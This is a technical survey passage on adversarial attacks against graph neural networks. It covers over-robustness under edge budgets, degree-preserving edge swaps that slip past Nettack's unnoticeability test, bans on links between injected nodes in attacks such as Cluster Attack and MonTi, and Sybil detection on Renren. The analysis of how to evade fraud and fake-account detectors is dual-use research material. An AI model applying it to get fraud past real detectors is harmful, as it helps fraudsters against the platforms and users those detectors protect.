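At K = 1, the two extra edges in Nettack's budget raise the share of victims whose true label can change from 55.4% to 99.4%. If all the victim's neighbours share its class, adding an equal number from the other class makes the edges favour neither class, so the features decide. Two more edges then favour the other class by 17.8 to 1. By this calculation, only about one victim in a hundred has features strong enough to outweigh those odds.

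The percentages are shares of victims, not of altered graphs. A budget that lets an attacker change a victim's true label also permits many graphs in which the label stays the same. So at K = 1 and three edits, a successful attack may have exposed a real error even if the victim is among the 46.8%. With one edit, the true label stays the same for about nine victims in ten. Gosch and colleagues call all the percentages lower bounds because they tested only one altered graph per victim and budget.

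This experiment does not cover injected nodes. Cluster Attack allows one new edge per victim, so the single-edge row is the closest comparison, but the coin flip does not assign a class to an injected node, and an attacker may also add edges to a victim's neighbours. The results are fairly reassuring for a cap this tight. They are much less reassuring for attacks that limit only the edges of each injected node, because many injected nodes can then link to one victim.

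### Errors in both directions

If the true class can change, a model can go wrong by changing its prediction or by keeping it. Gosch and colleagues define both errors for a model f and a reference classifier g, which must agree on the victim v in the clean graph G. An altered graph G̃ from the perturbation set is an adversarial example if

$$g(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v \quad\text{and}\quad f(\tilde G)_v\neq g(G)_v,$$

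so that the true class stays the same and the prediction changes. It is an over-robust example if

$$g(\tilde G)_v\neq g(G)_v \quad\text{and}\quad f(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v,$$

so that the true class changes and the prediction stays the same. The usual definition of an attack leaves out g and counts every changed prediction as a success for the attacker. It therefore also counts every unchanged prediction as a success for the model, including the over-robust ones.

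A model that puts every node in the same class gets a perfect score in a standard robustness test, because its prediction never changes and so it has no adversarial examples. But it has an over-robust example wherever an attacker can change the true class of a node the model had classified correctly.

Gosch and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when the task is to classify one newly added node. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible ordinary error, and when it is also used as the reference, it has no adversarial or over-robust examples. It is not known whether common GNNs can represent this classifier.

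Robustness alone is not enough, even in this stricter sense. A classifier that always outputs the opposite of the Bayes classifier has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions require a correct prediction on the clean graph.

### How much measured robustness is excess

For each victim, Gosch and colleagues counted the edits a model withstood before its prediction changed, divided by the victim's degree, and averaged the result over all victims. They then repeated the calculation, but stopped counting edits once the true class had changed. If the first average is R(f) and the second is R(f, g), the over-robust share is

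$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

Suppose a model withstands edits equal to 50% of a victim's degree on average, but only 35% when we count just the edits made before the victim's true class changes. The remaining 15 percentage points, or 30% of the model's measured robustness, are excess, because the model keeps its prediction after the true class has changed.

This share depends heavily on the attack. The table gives the results for a GCN with a budget equal to the victim's degree.

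| Attack | How it chooses edges | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂-weak | To nodes of the other class with the most similar features | 30.3% | 25.7% | 14.1% |
| DICE | To random nodes of the other class | 29.2% | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| SGA | By the gradients of a simplified model | 16.9% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| Nettack | By scores from a simplified model | 11.4% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| GR-BCD | By the gradients of the attacked model itself | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% |

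The 30.3% figure comes from an attack that Gosch and colleagues designed to be weak. It connects the victim to nodes from the other class that have similar features, so averaging over them hardly changes the values inside the GCN. The new edges do affect the Bayes classifier, because it uses the neighbours' known labels, which a GCN does not take as input at prediction time. Part of the excess therefore comes from this difference in inputs, and better training on the same inputs might not remove it.

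Label propagation is an older method that spreads known labels along edges and uses no features. Its over-robust share under the same attack at K = 0.5 was only 13.7%. When Gosch and colleagues applied label propagation to the GCN's outputs, the GCN's share fell from 30.3% to 20.9%, and its accuracy on clean graphs rose from 71.5% to 86.1%. These graphs have far more known labels than the usual benchmarks, which favours label propagation.

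Strong attacks leave less excess because they usually change the prediction before the true class changes, so they distort comparisons between models less. Under Nettack and GR-BCD, the usual measure ranked models much as the corrected one did, and only models that were already close changed positions. Under DICE, the two rankings disagreed. Label propagation was the least robust method by a wide margin on the usual measure, but after correction it was the most robust for K up to 0.5.

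A strong attack is less of a safeguard against excess robustness when the defence is also strong. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack against a network that ignores edges, so changing edges never changes its prediction. At K = 2, 19.2% of that network's measured robustness was excess, compared with 0.8% for the GCN. Any defence that withstood every attack within this budget would have the same problem, so a very high robustness score needs more scrutiny than a moderate one.

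### What carries over to real graphs

These figures are exact only for the artificial graphs. A second artificial model, in which a few nodes collect very many edges, gave similar over-robust shares, so the effect does not depend on one particular degree distribution. For real data, Gosch and colleagues had no reference classifier, so they could only look for signs of the same pattern.

One experiment on Cora-ML linked test nodes to nodes with similar features from one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. Most predictions withstood several times as many new edges as the node originally had. For nodes with a single edge, the median number of new edges withstood was more than ten. When only a small share of the nodes had labels for training, the average number for nodes with one edge was above 40 on all four citation graphs tested, although this counts edges to whichever class was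 hardest to reach. On Pubmed, most predictions seemed to withstand 128 new edges, the largest number tried.

A paper with one citation probably changes class if it gains 40 citations to another field. Gosch and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and only conjecture that the most robust quarter of predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust, meaning that they stay the same even after the node's true class has changed. Adding label propagation made the GCN much less robust there but only lowered its accuracy from 87.1% to 86.7%. This fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because accuracy on the clean graph doesn't measure whether an altered node keeps its true class.

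It is also unclear which value of K best describes a real graph. The Cora accuracies given earlier, 79.8% with edges and 55.9% without, suggest that edges matter a great deal there, which would put Cora among the settings where a few edits often change the class. But these accuracies can't be converted into a value of K, because Cora has seven classes and few training labels.

### Labels that edges do not decide

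In many applications, facts outside the graph determine the true label. An automated account is still automated after it befriends a hundred real people, and a fraudster who stages honest-looking payments is still a fraudster. In these cases, a changed prediction is an error no matter how many edges the attacker used, so preserving the label doesn't require a budget.

The artificial graphs can be read this way too, because the coin flip sets a node's label before the edges are generated, and editing the edges later does not change it. The Bayes classifier assigns a new class because it treats the altered edges as if they had arisen naturally. For labels of this kind, the percentages above measure how often an attack makes the wrong class the better-supported one. Such an attack does real harm, but it does not exploit a flaw that a better classifier could avoid using the same evidence. A defence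 that resists it has to give the edges less weight, which lowers accuracy on clean graphs if the edges are informative.

In other cases the true label does change. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over an ordinary social media account and uses it for malicious activity while trying to stay undetected. A model that keeps classifying the account as ordinary is over-robust, which helps the attacker.

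Inserting false citations into the database behind a citation graph doesn't change a paper's topic, but a paper that really cited those works would probably have a different topic. Threat models seldom specify which of these cases an edited edge represents, although this determines whether a changed prediction is a mistake.

### Tests of the degree distribution

Nettack's test of the degree distribution assumes that the share of nodes with x edges falls roughly as a power law, x^(−α), as it does in many networks. The test estimates α for the clean and the altered graph as

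$$\alpha\approx 1+|D|\left[\sum_{d\in D}\log\frac{d}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}$$

where D lists the degrees of all nodes with at least d_min edges. A likelihood-ratio test then compares two explanations of the data, one power law for both graphs or a separate one for each. Nettack keeps only changes after which a single power law still fits both graphs well enough.

This calculation uses only node degrees, so it doesn't depend on which nodes an edge connects. Gosch and colleagues give a simple way to exploit this. An attacker replaces two edges, one between i and j and one between u and v, with edges between i and v and between u and j. All four nodes keep their degrees, so the test statistic does not change. If i and j belong to one class and u and v to the other, both new edges connect different classes. An attacker who repeats the swap can turn a graph in which most edges connect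 similar nodes into one in which most connect different ones.

Each swap takes four edits, so Cora's 5% budget of 271 edits allows 67 swaps. These could replace one same-class neighbour with a neighbour of the other class for each of 268 nodes. Each node would have only two edges changed, which also satisfies a local budget of two. In the artificial model, that is enough to bring a node with two neighbours of its own class to even odds.

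A similar swap defeats a test of degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. The attacker only has to choose two edges whose corresponding ends have equal degrees.

Gosch and colleagues checked whether the degree test helps in practice by running Nettack with and without it on artificial graphs that follow a power law. The over-robust share was nearly the same either way at every budget they tried, and for a GCN at K = 0.1 it was higher with the test. This is direct evidence that preserving the degree distribution does not preserve the true label.

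Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined how much evading such tests weakens an attack. They tested four measures: two based on node degrees, one on how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and one on homophily, the similarity between linked nodes. For each measure, they used an existing attack to generate four times as many edges as the budget allowed, then kept the edges that raised the measure least. On Cora, this lowered the scores by 64% to 100% and reduced the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points. For two of the measures, the attack became slightly stronger.

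The tests also missed large attacks. After the same kind of selection, none of the four measures showed a statistically significant difference until the attacker had changed more than 10% of the edges. This is unsurprising because the measures cover the whole graph. Four edits can replace the neighbourhood of one victim in Cora, but they hardly affect a distribution of 2,708 degrees. Jo and colleagues were studying detection, so their results don't show how often the true label changed. But the tests rule out few effective attacks, so they probably rule out few that change the victim's class.

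### Threat models since then

Many papers still limit attacks only by counting edges. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, tailored attacks to seven defences and found that most were little or no better than an undefended GCN. They limited the attacks only by the number of edges changed, and for single victims the limit was the victim's degree. In the artificial graphs with K = 1, that budget can change the most likely class of 55.4% of victims. Their main conclusion probably still holds, because the undefended GCN was attacked with the same budget and strong attacks of this kind showed little over-robustness, but the absolute accuracies under attack are harder to interpret.

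*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar limit, restricting only the number of added edges, and proves for a simplified one-layer GCN that victims with few edges are easier to attack. In the artificial graphs, the true class of these victims also changes after the fewest edits, so successful attacks on them are the ones that most need to be checked for a change in true class.

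*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) claims its attack is stealthy because the change in homophily over the whole graph is bounded. That change can stay tiny even when one victim's neighbourhood is entirely replaced. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) addresses defence and defines its perturbation set by how many training labels and edges an attacker may change. If that set includes graphs in which the victim's true class is different, proving that the prediction never changes also proves that the model is over-robust.

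Defining a perturbation set so that it always preserves labels would require a reference classifier for real graphs, and Jo and colleagues describe extending the synthetic analysis in this way as non-trivial. Papers can still make their results easier to judge by reporting success separately for each number of edits at the victim. This takes little extra computation for attacks such as Nettack that choose one edge at a time, because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, a run with a large budget also produces the attacks for all smaller budgets. A success after one edit is strong evidence of a classifier error, while a success that needed more edits than the victim had edges may only show that the victim's neighbourhood now belongs to another class.

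## Forbidding links between injected nodes and what it costs the attacker

An edge budget limits how many edges an attacker may add. A ban on links between injected nodes limits where those edges can go. In the enlarged adjacency matrix, it sets the lower-right block to zero:

$$A_{\text{inj}}=0$$

Every new edge must then connect an injected node to a node that was in the graph before the attack.

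Banning links between injected nodes is different from capping their degree. An injected node linked only to 271 existing nodes satisfies the ban but exceeds any reasonable degree cap. If two injected nodes link to each other and to one victim each, they have two edges apiece, so they satisfy a cap of two but break the ban.

The ban doesn't stop injected nodes from sharing a victim either. The number of two-step routes between injected nodes i and j is the (i, j) entry of

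$$BB^{T}+A_{\text{inj}}^{2}$$

The first term counts the existing nodes that both i and j link to, and the second counts routes through a third injected node. The ban removes only the second term, so two injected nodes that both link to v are still two steps apart. To keep them further apart, a threat model must also limit each existing node to one new edge. In Cluster Attack, injected nodes can link only to victims and each victim gets one new edge, so two injected nodes are never closer than three steps. A three-step route must pass through two victims that already share an edge.

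### Which attacks allow these links

Wang and colleagues forbid links between injected nodes in Cluster Attack because they expect detectors to find connected injected nodes more easily. Lan and Yuan also forbid these links in their 2026 attack, TIRBA, where the attacker can connect injected nodes only to original nodes.

NIPA allows links between injected nodes. For each new edge, the attacker picks an injected node and then any other node in the enlarged graph, injected or not. GA2C also allows these links, since its algorithm counts them toward the edge limit. MonTi allows them too.

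Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, also leave the block open to the attacker. Their edge budget is

$$\|B\|_0+\tfrac12\|A_{\text{inj}}\|_0\le\Delta$$

where ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. Each link between injected nodes fills two entries of the block, so the factor of one half makes it cost the same as any other edge. It is less clear whether their algorithm, AFGSM, ever adds such a link. It injects nodes one at a time and treats the graph from the previous step, including earlier injected nodes, as the graph to attack. Read literally, this lets a later node link to an earlier one, but the derivation describes edges only to nodes of the original graph.

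In GANI, Fang and colleagues write the block for links between injected nodes as O. AFGSM uses the same letter for a block the attacker can fill, but O is also a common symbol for a zero matrix. Fang and colleagues also describe the attacker as connecting the injected nodes to the original graph, which suggests a ban on links between injected nodes, though their definition of the attacked graph doesn't state one.

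| Attack | Links between injected nodes |
|---|---|
| Cluster Attack | Forbidden |
| TIRBA (2026) | Forbidden |
| NIPA (2019) | Allowed |
| GA2C (2022) | Allowed |
| MonTi (2025) | Allowed |
| AFGSM (2020) | Allowed by the threat model, unclear in the algorithm |
| GANI (2022) | Probably forbidden, but not stated |

An attack that allows links between injected nodes may still use few of them. Sun and colleagues compared NIPA with a random attack that first links injected nodes to each other at the clean graph's density, then uses the rest of its budget for random edges to existing nodes. If the attacker adds a share r of new nodes, the first step uses about r/2 of the budget, or 5% at the largest share they tested.

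The only evidence on NIPA itself is indirect. On Pubmed, injecting 10% new nodes added about 8,900 edges and raised the number of triangles from 12,520 to 14,912. Sun and colleagues infer that the attack forms triangles so that each connection affects more nodes. The counts don't show how many of these triangles contain two linked injected nodes, which the ban would rule out, and how many contain one injected node and two existing nodes that already shared an edge, which the ban allows.

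### What a link can do for the attacker

A link between two injected nodes lets one affect the victim through the other. In the toy graph, suppose the attacker links an injected node s₁ to the victim v and a second injected node s₂ only to s₁, both with the feature −t. The victim gains only one edge, but s₂ is two steps away, close enough to affect a two-layer model's output for v.

After the first layer v holds (3 − t)/4, as it did with one injected node. But s₁ now holds (1 − 2t)/3 instead of (1 − t)/2, because the mean at s₁ includes a second value of −t. The second layer gives v

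$$\frac14\left(\frac{3-t}{4}+1+1+\frac{1-2t}{3}\right)=\frac{37-11t}{48}$$

This is negative when t exceeds 37/11, or about 3.36. The threshold is 4.33 without s₂ and 2.57 if both injected nodes link directly to v. The relay through s₁ therefore helps the attacker, but less than a second direct edge to the victim would.

Averages with equal weights may exaggerate the effect, so the table also gives thresholds for a GCN's aggregation weights. These thresholds still leave out the learned weights and the nonlinear function.

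| Where the attacker places injected nodes | New edges at v | New edges in total | Threshold for t, plain means | Threshold for t, GCN weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at v | 1 | 1 | 4.33 | 3.57 |
| One at v, a second behind it | 1 | 2 | 3.36 | 3.16 |
| One at v, one at v's neighbour a | 1 | 2 | 2.69 | 2.11 |
| Two at v, not linked | 2 | 2 | 2.57 | 1.97 |
| Two at v, linked to each other | 2 | 3 | 1.88 | 1.80 |
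| Three at v, not linked | 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.43 |

If the attacker can use the whole edge budget at v, forbidding links between injected nodes weakens the attack only a little. With a budget of two edges, the best placement doesn't use such a link. With three, linking two injected nodes is slightly better than attaching a third injected node to v under plain means, but clearly worse with GCN weights.

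The ban matters more when the threat model also caps the new edges at each victim. If v can gain only one edge, the relay is a way to add influence without breaking the cap. With m injected nodes behind s₁, the threshold under plain means is

$$t>\frac{11m+26}{5m+6}$$

The threshold falls to 3 with two relayed nodes and approaches 2.2 as their number m grows. Six or more relayed nodes lower it further than a second direct edge with no nodes relayed through it. With GCN weights, no number of relayed nodes lowers the threshold below about 2.3, so a second direct edge always lowers it further.

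Even with one new edge per victim, an attacker who respects the ban may have a better option than the relay. In the toy graph, linking the second injected node to v's neighbour a lowers the threshold to 2.69. This works well because a has only one other edge. Under plain means, the relay becomes the better choice once the neighbour has more than four edges. Linking to a also changes a's own class when t exceeds about 1.77, well before v changes class, whereas with the relay a keeps its class until t reaches 7. The ban therefore hinders the attacker most when the threat model also puts the victims' neighbours off limits or requires them to keep their labels.

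Links between injected nodes also help the attacker when several victims share an injected node. Suppose s₁ links to v and to a distant victim w, whose neighbourhood also has features of +1. The value from w moves s₁ towards the clean class, and the threshold for v rises from 4.33 to about 5.86. If the attacker then links s₂ to s₁, the mean at s₁ covers two values of +1 and two of −t, and the threshold returns to exactly 4.33. Under plain means, adding one relayed node therefore offsets the effect of one extra victim.

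### Why the ban costs little where authors impose it

Cluster Attack has the other restrictions that make the ban matter in the toy graph. The attacker can link only to victims, and each victim gains one edge. But Wang and colleagues also limit the total number of edge ends at the injected nodes:

$$\sum_{u\ \text{injected}} d(u)\le \text{number of victims}$$

where d(u) is the degree of injected node u. One edge to each victim uses up the whole budget. A link between two injected nodes would raise the degree of both, so it would count twice, and the attacker would have to leave two victims without an edge to pay for it. With ten victims and four injected nodes, a common setting in their experiments, lifting the ban alone would open up six possible links and leave no budget for any of them. The ban would only start to matter if the total budget were larger.

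The ban also still allows one kind of relay, through another victim. If v and b in the toy graph are both victims and each has its own injected node, v's injected node is two steps from b, and b's is two steps from v. Both victims then change class when t exceeds 3, so each helps the attack on the other more than a single relayed node would.

Wang and colleagues mention this route but leave it out of their theoretical analysis because direct neighbours usually have the most influence. The route was probably rare in their experiments, which drew victims at random. Ten random victims in Cora have on average about 0.07 edges between them, or one edge in every fifteen runs. The route would be much more common among victims who know each other.

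In TIRBA, the ban could matter only in a separate test on Cora and Pubmed, where Lan and Yuan injected more than one node per target. The misclassification rate rose with the number of injected nodes and then levelled off, but they did not run a version with links for comparison. The attack also connects every injected node to the target, so even without the ban, no injected node could serve purely as a relay. Links could still help the attack in the way the table shows for the two linked nodes at v.

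Chen and colleagues' proof that injection attacks can do at least as much damage as modification attacks still holds when attackers can't link injected nodes to each other, because the proof uses no such links.

### MonTi and groups of fraudsters

Choi and colleagues designed MonTi for victims that belong to the same fraud gang. In GossipCop-S, a graph linking news articles that the same users shared on Twitter, a gang is the set of fake articles that one user tweeted. In YelpChi, a graph of reviews, a gang consists of fake reviews by the same user, or of the same product in the same month. LifeIns contains claims from an anonymous insurance company, whose experts grouped the fraudulent ones into gangs.

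The attack first selects up to 128 candidate nodes within two hops of the victims, using a learned score. A transformer, a neural network that can relate every item in a set to every other, then processes the victims, the candidates and the injected nodes together. It produces the features of all the injected nodes and a vector rᵢ for every node in the set. The score for an edge between injected node i and any other node j is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

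$$e_{ij}=\frac{r_i\cdot r_j}{\|r_i\|\,\|r_j\|}$$

MonTi gives each injected node one edge to a victim. It then assigns the remaining edges to the highest-scoring pairs, which can connect an injected node to a victim, a candidate or another injected node. An injected node can therefore link directly to one member of the gang and influence others through a second injected node.

Choi and colleagues trained the attack on a GCN as a substitute model and then tested it on three models built for fraud detection. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select which neighbours to use, partly by similarity, and GAGA merges neighbours in groups. The three rival attacks in the table don't use links between injected nodes. Cluster Attack forbids them, and Choi and colleagues say that TDGIA and G-NIA leave them out. They also extended G-NIA from one injected node to several. The figures are the percentages of fraudulent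 victims that each model classified as honest.

| Graph | Model | No attack | G-NIA | TDGIA | Cluster Attack | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 60.7 | 55.2 | 57.1 | 88.4 |
| | PC-GNN | 55.6 | 66.3 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 89.4 |
| | GAGA | 21.7 | 25.8 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 41.3 |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 34.8 | 30.1 | 30.0 | 55.6 |
| | PC-GNN | 59.1 | 63.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 94.2 |
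| | GAGA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 29.6 |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 15.9 | 18.3 | Did not finish | 18.6 |
| | PC-GNN | 16.2 | 16.3 | 18.3 | Did not finish | 19.8 |
| | GAGA | 15.7 | 17.1 | 23.4 | Did not finish | 27.3 |

MonTi's lead is very large on GossipCop-S and small on LifeIns. GA2C, which allows links between injected nodes, ran out of memory in most settings but slightly outperformed MonTi against PC-GNN on LifeIns, at 20.1%.

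Choi and colleagues attribute MonTi's lead partly to its wider search, which includes links between injected nodes. The comparison isn't enough to confirm this because the attacks differ in many other ways. Cluster Attack, for instance, normally improves its injected features by querying the attacked model, but here it had to rely on the substitute model.

### How much of the lead could come from links

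Links between injected nodes cannot explain all of MonTi's lead over G-NIA. On GossipCop-S, the attacker injects only one node for the smallest gangs, so no such links are possible. Choi and colleagues found that MonTi still beat G-NIA on these gangs by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. For gangs with more than 1,000 victims and neighbours, the lead was 23 to 33 points. Links may explain part of this increase, but a larger gang also gives the attacker more choice about which victims and neighbours to connect.

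A separate test with one victim, one injected node and one edge supports the same conclusion. Against a GCN, MonTi reached a misclassification rate of 96.4% on a graph of Amazon products and 85.3% on Pubmed, compared with 94.9% and 82.0% for the best competing attacks.

Choi and colleagues don't report how many links MonTi made between injected nodes, but the average sizes give a rough upper limit. Δ injected nodes have Δ(Δ − 1)/2 possible links between them, and each injected node must use one edge to connect to a victim.

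| Graph | Victims per gang | Injected nodes | Edge budget | Most edges to victims | Most links between injected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 11.6 | 52.0 | 2,356 | About 600 | About 1,330 |
| YelpChi | 4.9 | 25.4 | 2,120 | About 120 | About 310 |
| LifeIns | 5.5 | 18.6 | 130 | About 100 | About 110 |

On YelpChi, links between injected nodes can take up at most about 15% of the budget, and most edges have to go to candidates. Links between injected nodes are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for MonTi's success there. On GossipCop-S, they could take up more than half of the budget.

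Choi and colleagues tested a variant on GossipCop-S that removes the candidates entirely, so injected nodes can link only to victims and to each other. At the average sizes, the budget is larger than the number of available edges, so this variant would link every injected node to every other. It made CARE-GNN misclassify 88.2% of victims, compared with 88.8% for the full attack in the same runs. Against GAGA, the rates were 40.7% and 43.7%. Heavy linking between injected nodes evidently doesn't ruin the attack, but this result can't show whether the links help or just use up spare budget.

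Other variants had larger effects. Random edges among victims, candidates and injected nodes reduced the rate against CARE-GNN to 79.6%, and features copied from random existing nodes reduced it to 78.2%. Against GAGA, random edges lowered the rate by only about four points, while copied features lowered it by 18, which means that much of the attack's strength against GAGA comes from the injected features.

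Choi and colleagues also argue that creating all the injected nodes at once gives the attacker an advantage over adding them one by one, because a node added early can't take later ones into account. Wang, Luo and colleagues had tested both methods in 2020 by adapting older attacks to injection, with links between injected nodes allowed. The attacker could use ten nodes and 20 edges per target, and a GCN on Cora classified 92.8% of the targets correctly before the attack. Meta-attack reduced this to 18.8% when it injected all the nodes at once and to 24.8% when it added them one by one. FGSM, a simpler gradient method, did better adding them one by one, reducing accuracy to 25.6%, compared with 29.2% when it injected them all at once. They found no significant difference for Nettack. The advantage of creating all the nodes together therefore seems to depend on the attack.

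None of the experiments on Cluster Attack, TIRBA or MonTi compares the same attack with and without links between injected nodes, so they don't measure how much the ban weakens an attack on a trained model. MonTi would be a good first test because it has enough injected nodes and edges for the ban to matter. Its code already excludes self-loops and duplicate edges from the score matrix, and could exclude links between injected nodes the same way while keeping the edge budget fixed. The result would probably depend on the graph, since an attacker on YelpChi has many other places to put the edges, while one on GossipCop-S without candidates has almost none.

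## Whether unlinked injected nodes escape detection

Wang and colleagues forbade links between injected nodes in Cluster Attack because they expected detectors to find connected nodes more easily. This assumes that attackers' nodes tend to link to one another, that detectors search for such links, and that an injected node without them is harder to find. Research on fake accounts in social networks bears on all three assumptions, and experiments on graph neural networks add evidence about the third.

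### Searching for a narrow cut

A Sybil is a fake account run by someone who controls many accounts. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, describe four detectors, SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp, that share two assumptions. The first is that an attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them freely, which makes each one look more legitimate. The second is that genuine users mostly turn down strangers, so few edges, known as attack edges, connect Sybils to genuine users. If both assumptions hold, the Sybils form a dense cluster that could be separated from the rest of the network by removing a few edges.

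SumUp looks for the cut by calculating how much flow the edges can carry. The other three use random walks, which start at one account and repeatedly move to a random friend. Suppose a cluster has m edges among its Sybils and c attack edges. Each internal edge has both ends in the cluster and each attack edge has one, so a walk that has settled inside the cluster leaves it at the next step with a probability of about

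$$\frac{c}{2m+c}$$

If 100 Sybils have 500 edges among them and 20 attack edges to genuine users, a random walk among the Sybils has, on average, about a 2% chance of leaving at each step. Walks rarely cross between Sybils and genuine users in either direction.

Forbidding links between injected nodes sets m to zero, and the probability becomes 100%. Every walk that reaches an injected node returns to an original node on its next step, so there is no cluster to cut off. The argument for the ban is sound against this family of detectors. However, the attacker may need more attack edges, because connecting 100 unlinked Sybils to the network takes at least 100, while the linked ones in the example shared 20.

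Later detectors kept the same idea. SybilRank, for example, ranks accounts by how likely a short random walk from a known genuine account is to end at them, adjusted for their number of friends. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, write that these algorithms usually rely on most edges joining accounts of the same kind. Their designers usually test them on synthetic graphs built to have this property, which many real networks lack.

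### The banned accounts on Renren

Yang and colleagues checked the assumption on Renren, then the largest social network in China, with 120 million users. The company gave them data on the friendships of 667,723 Sybils that it had banned between 2008 and February 2011. A detector that the researchers had built with Renren found about 100,000 of these, and the company's earlier methods found the rest.

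Most of the accounts had no link to another Sybil. The paper is inconsistent about the share, which it gives as over 70% in the introduction and 80% in the conclusion. The introduction also says that 65,000 accounts made up 69% of the linked ones, which implies about 94,000 linked accounts and an unlinked share of 86%.

The linked accounts formed 7,094 separate groups, 98% of which had fewer than ten members. The five largest are shown here, with the walk probability calculated from the formula above.

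| Sybils in the group | Edges among them | Attack edges | Genuine users reached | Chance that a walk leaves at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63,541 | 134,941 | 9,848,881 | 6,497,179 | 97.3% |
| 631 | 1,153 | 1,040,745 | 21,014 | 99.8% |
| 68 | 67 | 7,761 | 7,702 | 98.3% |
| 51 | 50 | 15,349 | 15,179 | 99.4% |
| 37 | 40 | 14,431 | 13,886 | 99.4% |

In the largest group, the average Sybil had about four Sybil friends and 155 genuine ones. Every group had more attack edges to genuine users than internal edges between Sybils, so none met the condition that community-based detectors depend on.

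Even these few links seem to have been mostly accidental. An attacker who linked Sybils on purpose would probably do it before approaching genuine users. Yang and colleagues plotted the order in which 1,000 Sybils from the largest group made friends, and found that links to other Sybils came at almost random points for all but a handful of accounts. They also found that three programs attackers used to manage Sybils on Renren were all advertised as searching the network for popular users to befriend. Successful Sybils are popular too, so the programs would sometimes have picked them, and 80% of the Sybils in a checked sample had accepted every request they received.

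On Renren, attackers' nodes did not tend to link to one another. This makes a ban on links between injected nodes fairly realistic, but it undercuts the argument that unlinked nodes escape detection, since these accounts were caught anyway. But the data cover only accounts that Renren had banned. If its earlier methods were poor at finding linked groups, the true share of linked Sybils was higher. The accounts also existed mainly to spread advertising, so they had little reason to befriend other Sybils, which are no use as an audience.

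Other attackers may have more reason to link their accounts. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey by Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, says that some fake accounts form dense clusters to reinforce their presence, while others refuse links to fake accounts to look more authentic. In their work on user resistance, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan assume that an attacker copies the friendships among a group of genuine users. They argue that attackers who don't do this are easy to detect from simple features of the graph, which is nearly the opposite of the argument for banning links between injected nodes. Yet they also expect some Sybils to reject requests from suspected Sybils to avoid detection. These are assumptions about attackers rather than counts of real accounts, so they don't show which behaviour is more common now.

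### Catching accounts without links between them

The detector that Yang and colleagues built for Renren identifies Sybils by their behaviour and doesn't use links between them. They compared 1,000 Sybils with 1,000 genuine users, whose status a team of volunteers had checked by hand, and found several differences, three of which the deployed detector uses.

Sybils sent friend requests much faster than genuine users. A cut-off of 40 requests an hour identified about 70% of Sybils without flagging any genuine user in the sample. On average, 26% of Sybils' requests were accepted, compared with 79% for genuine users.

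The third signal is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a user's friends who are also friends with each other. It averaged 0.0386 for genuine users and 0.0006 for Sybils, counting only each user's first 50 friends. Fifty friends make 1,225 pairs, so the average genuine user had about 47 pairs of connected friends and the average Sybil had fewer than one.

A rule with cut-offs on these three measures caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the genuine users. Applied unchanged to 120 million accounts, the rule would wrongly flag about 600,000 people at that rate, nearly as many as the Sybils in the study. The version that Renren deployed adjusts its cut-offs as it runs, and administrators used it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of those accounts had no links to other Sybils, but none of the three measures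 requires such links.

The graphs on which researchers test attacks lack two of the signals, because an adjacency matrix records accepted friendships but not when requests were made or how many were turned down. At Renren's acceptance rate, an attacker would need to send about 40 requests to gain ten edges, and about 30 would be refused, but an edge budget counts only the ten edges. The attacker also can't choose who accepts, whereas most threat models let an injected node link to any victim.

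Injected nodes' low clustering is visible in the graph, and banning links between them can lower it further. In Cluster Attack, an injected node links only to victims, and randomly chosen victims hardly ever share an edge, so its clustering coefficient is nearly always zero. If two injected nodes shared a victim and also linked to each other, the three nodes would form a triangle and the injected nodes' coefficients would rise. The signal is weak in small attacks, though. With four injected nodes and ten victims, each injected node has two or three neighbours, and many ordinary nodes with so few neighbours have no triangles either.

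### Shared victims and shared devices

Other detectors look for accounts that have too much in common. Ban and Duan (2018), in *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs*, place accounts on one side of a graph and their targets on the other, such as the products they review or the people they follow. Edges run only between the two sides, so accounts never link to each other. Fraudsters still stand out because their limited resources lead them to use the same accounts for several jobs, which creates a dense block of accounts and targets.

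Their method gives each target a score based on how many accounts link to it:

$$f(\text{target})=\log\frac{\text{number of edges in the graph}}{\text{number of accounts linked to the target}+c}$$

where c is a small constant. An account's score is the sum over its targets. In a graph with a million edges, a target with ten followers adds about 11.5 (using natural logarithms and ignoring c), and one with 100,000 followers adds 2.3. Following a celebrity together is normal, but following the same obscure account is suspicious. Attacks on graph neural networks succeed most easily against victims with few edges, which are the targets that this score weights most heavily.

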